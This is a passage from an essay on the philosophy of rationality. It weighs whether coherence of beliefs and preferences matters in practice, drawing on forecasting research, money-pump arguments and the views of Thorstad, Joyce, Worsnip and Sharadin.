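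All of these results are compatible with Thorstad's claim that the most coherent methods are often not the most accurate. Able people could be more coherent and more accurate than others, and still have to give up some coherence to improve their accuracy further.

### Costs and requirements

The evidence favours paying some attention to coherence. A forecaster should check that her probabilities add up, and people who use her forecasts should care whether they do. But neither should worry more about coherence than about the facts. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 people in South Africa died because a government that doubted HIV causes AIDS failed to provide treatment in time. Someone who was 99% sure that HIV was not the cause and 1% sure that it was would have been coherent.

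A cost gives Ravi a practical reason to be consistent only if he wants to avoid it, so no measurement of costs could show that he must be consistent whatever he wants. Even if inconsistency cost nothing, Worsnip could still say that Ravi's beliefs about tax clash and that Ravi has a reason to avoid the clash. Gustafsson never predicted that people with circular preferences would lose money in real life, so the 107 articles without a money pump don't count against him. The survey of economists doesn't refute Joyce's argument either, because Joyce compares an incoherent person's credences with other credences she could have had, not with those of her colleagues.

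The evidence matters more to instrumentalists. Sharadin thinks that following the evidence seems compulsory because it is useful to nearly everyone nearly all the time. Explaining the apparent authority of consistency in the same way would require inconsistency to harm people fairly often, and researchers have found few clear examples. The best reply is probably that people have already got rid of the most harmful inconsistencies. Hardly anyone steps into the road believing both that it is clear and that a lorry is coming. Psychologists study the inconsistencies that people still have, which may persist because they do little harm.
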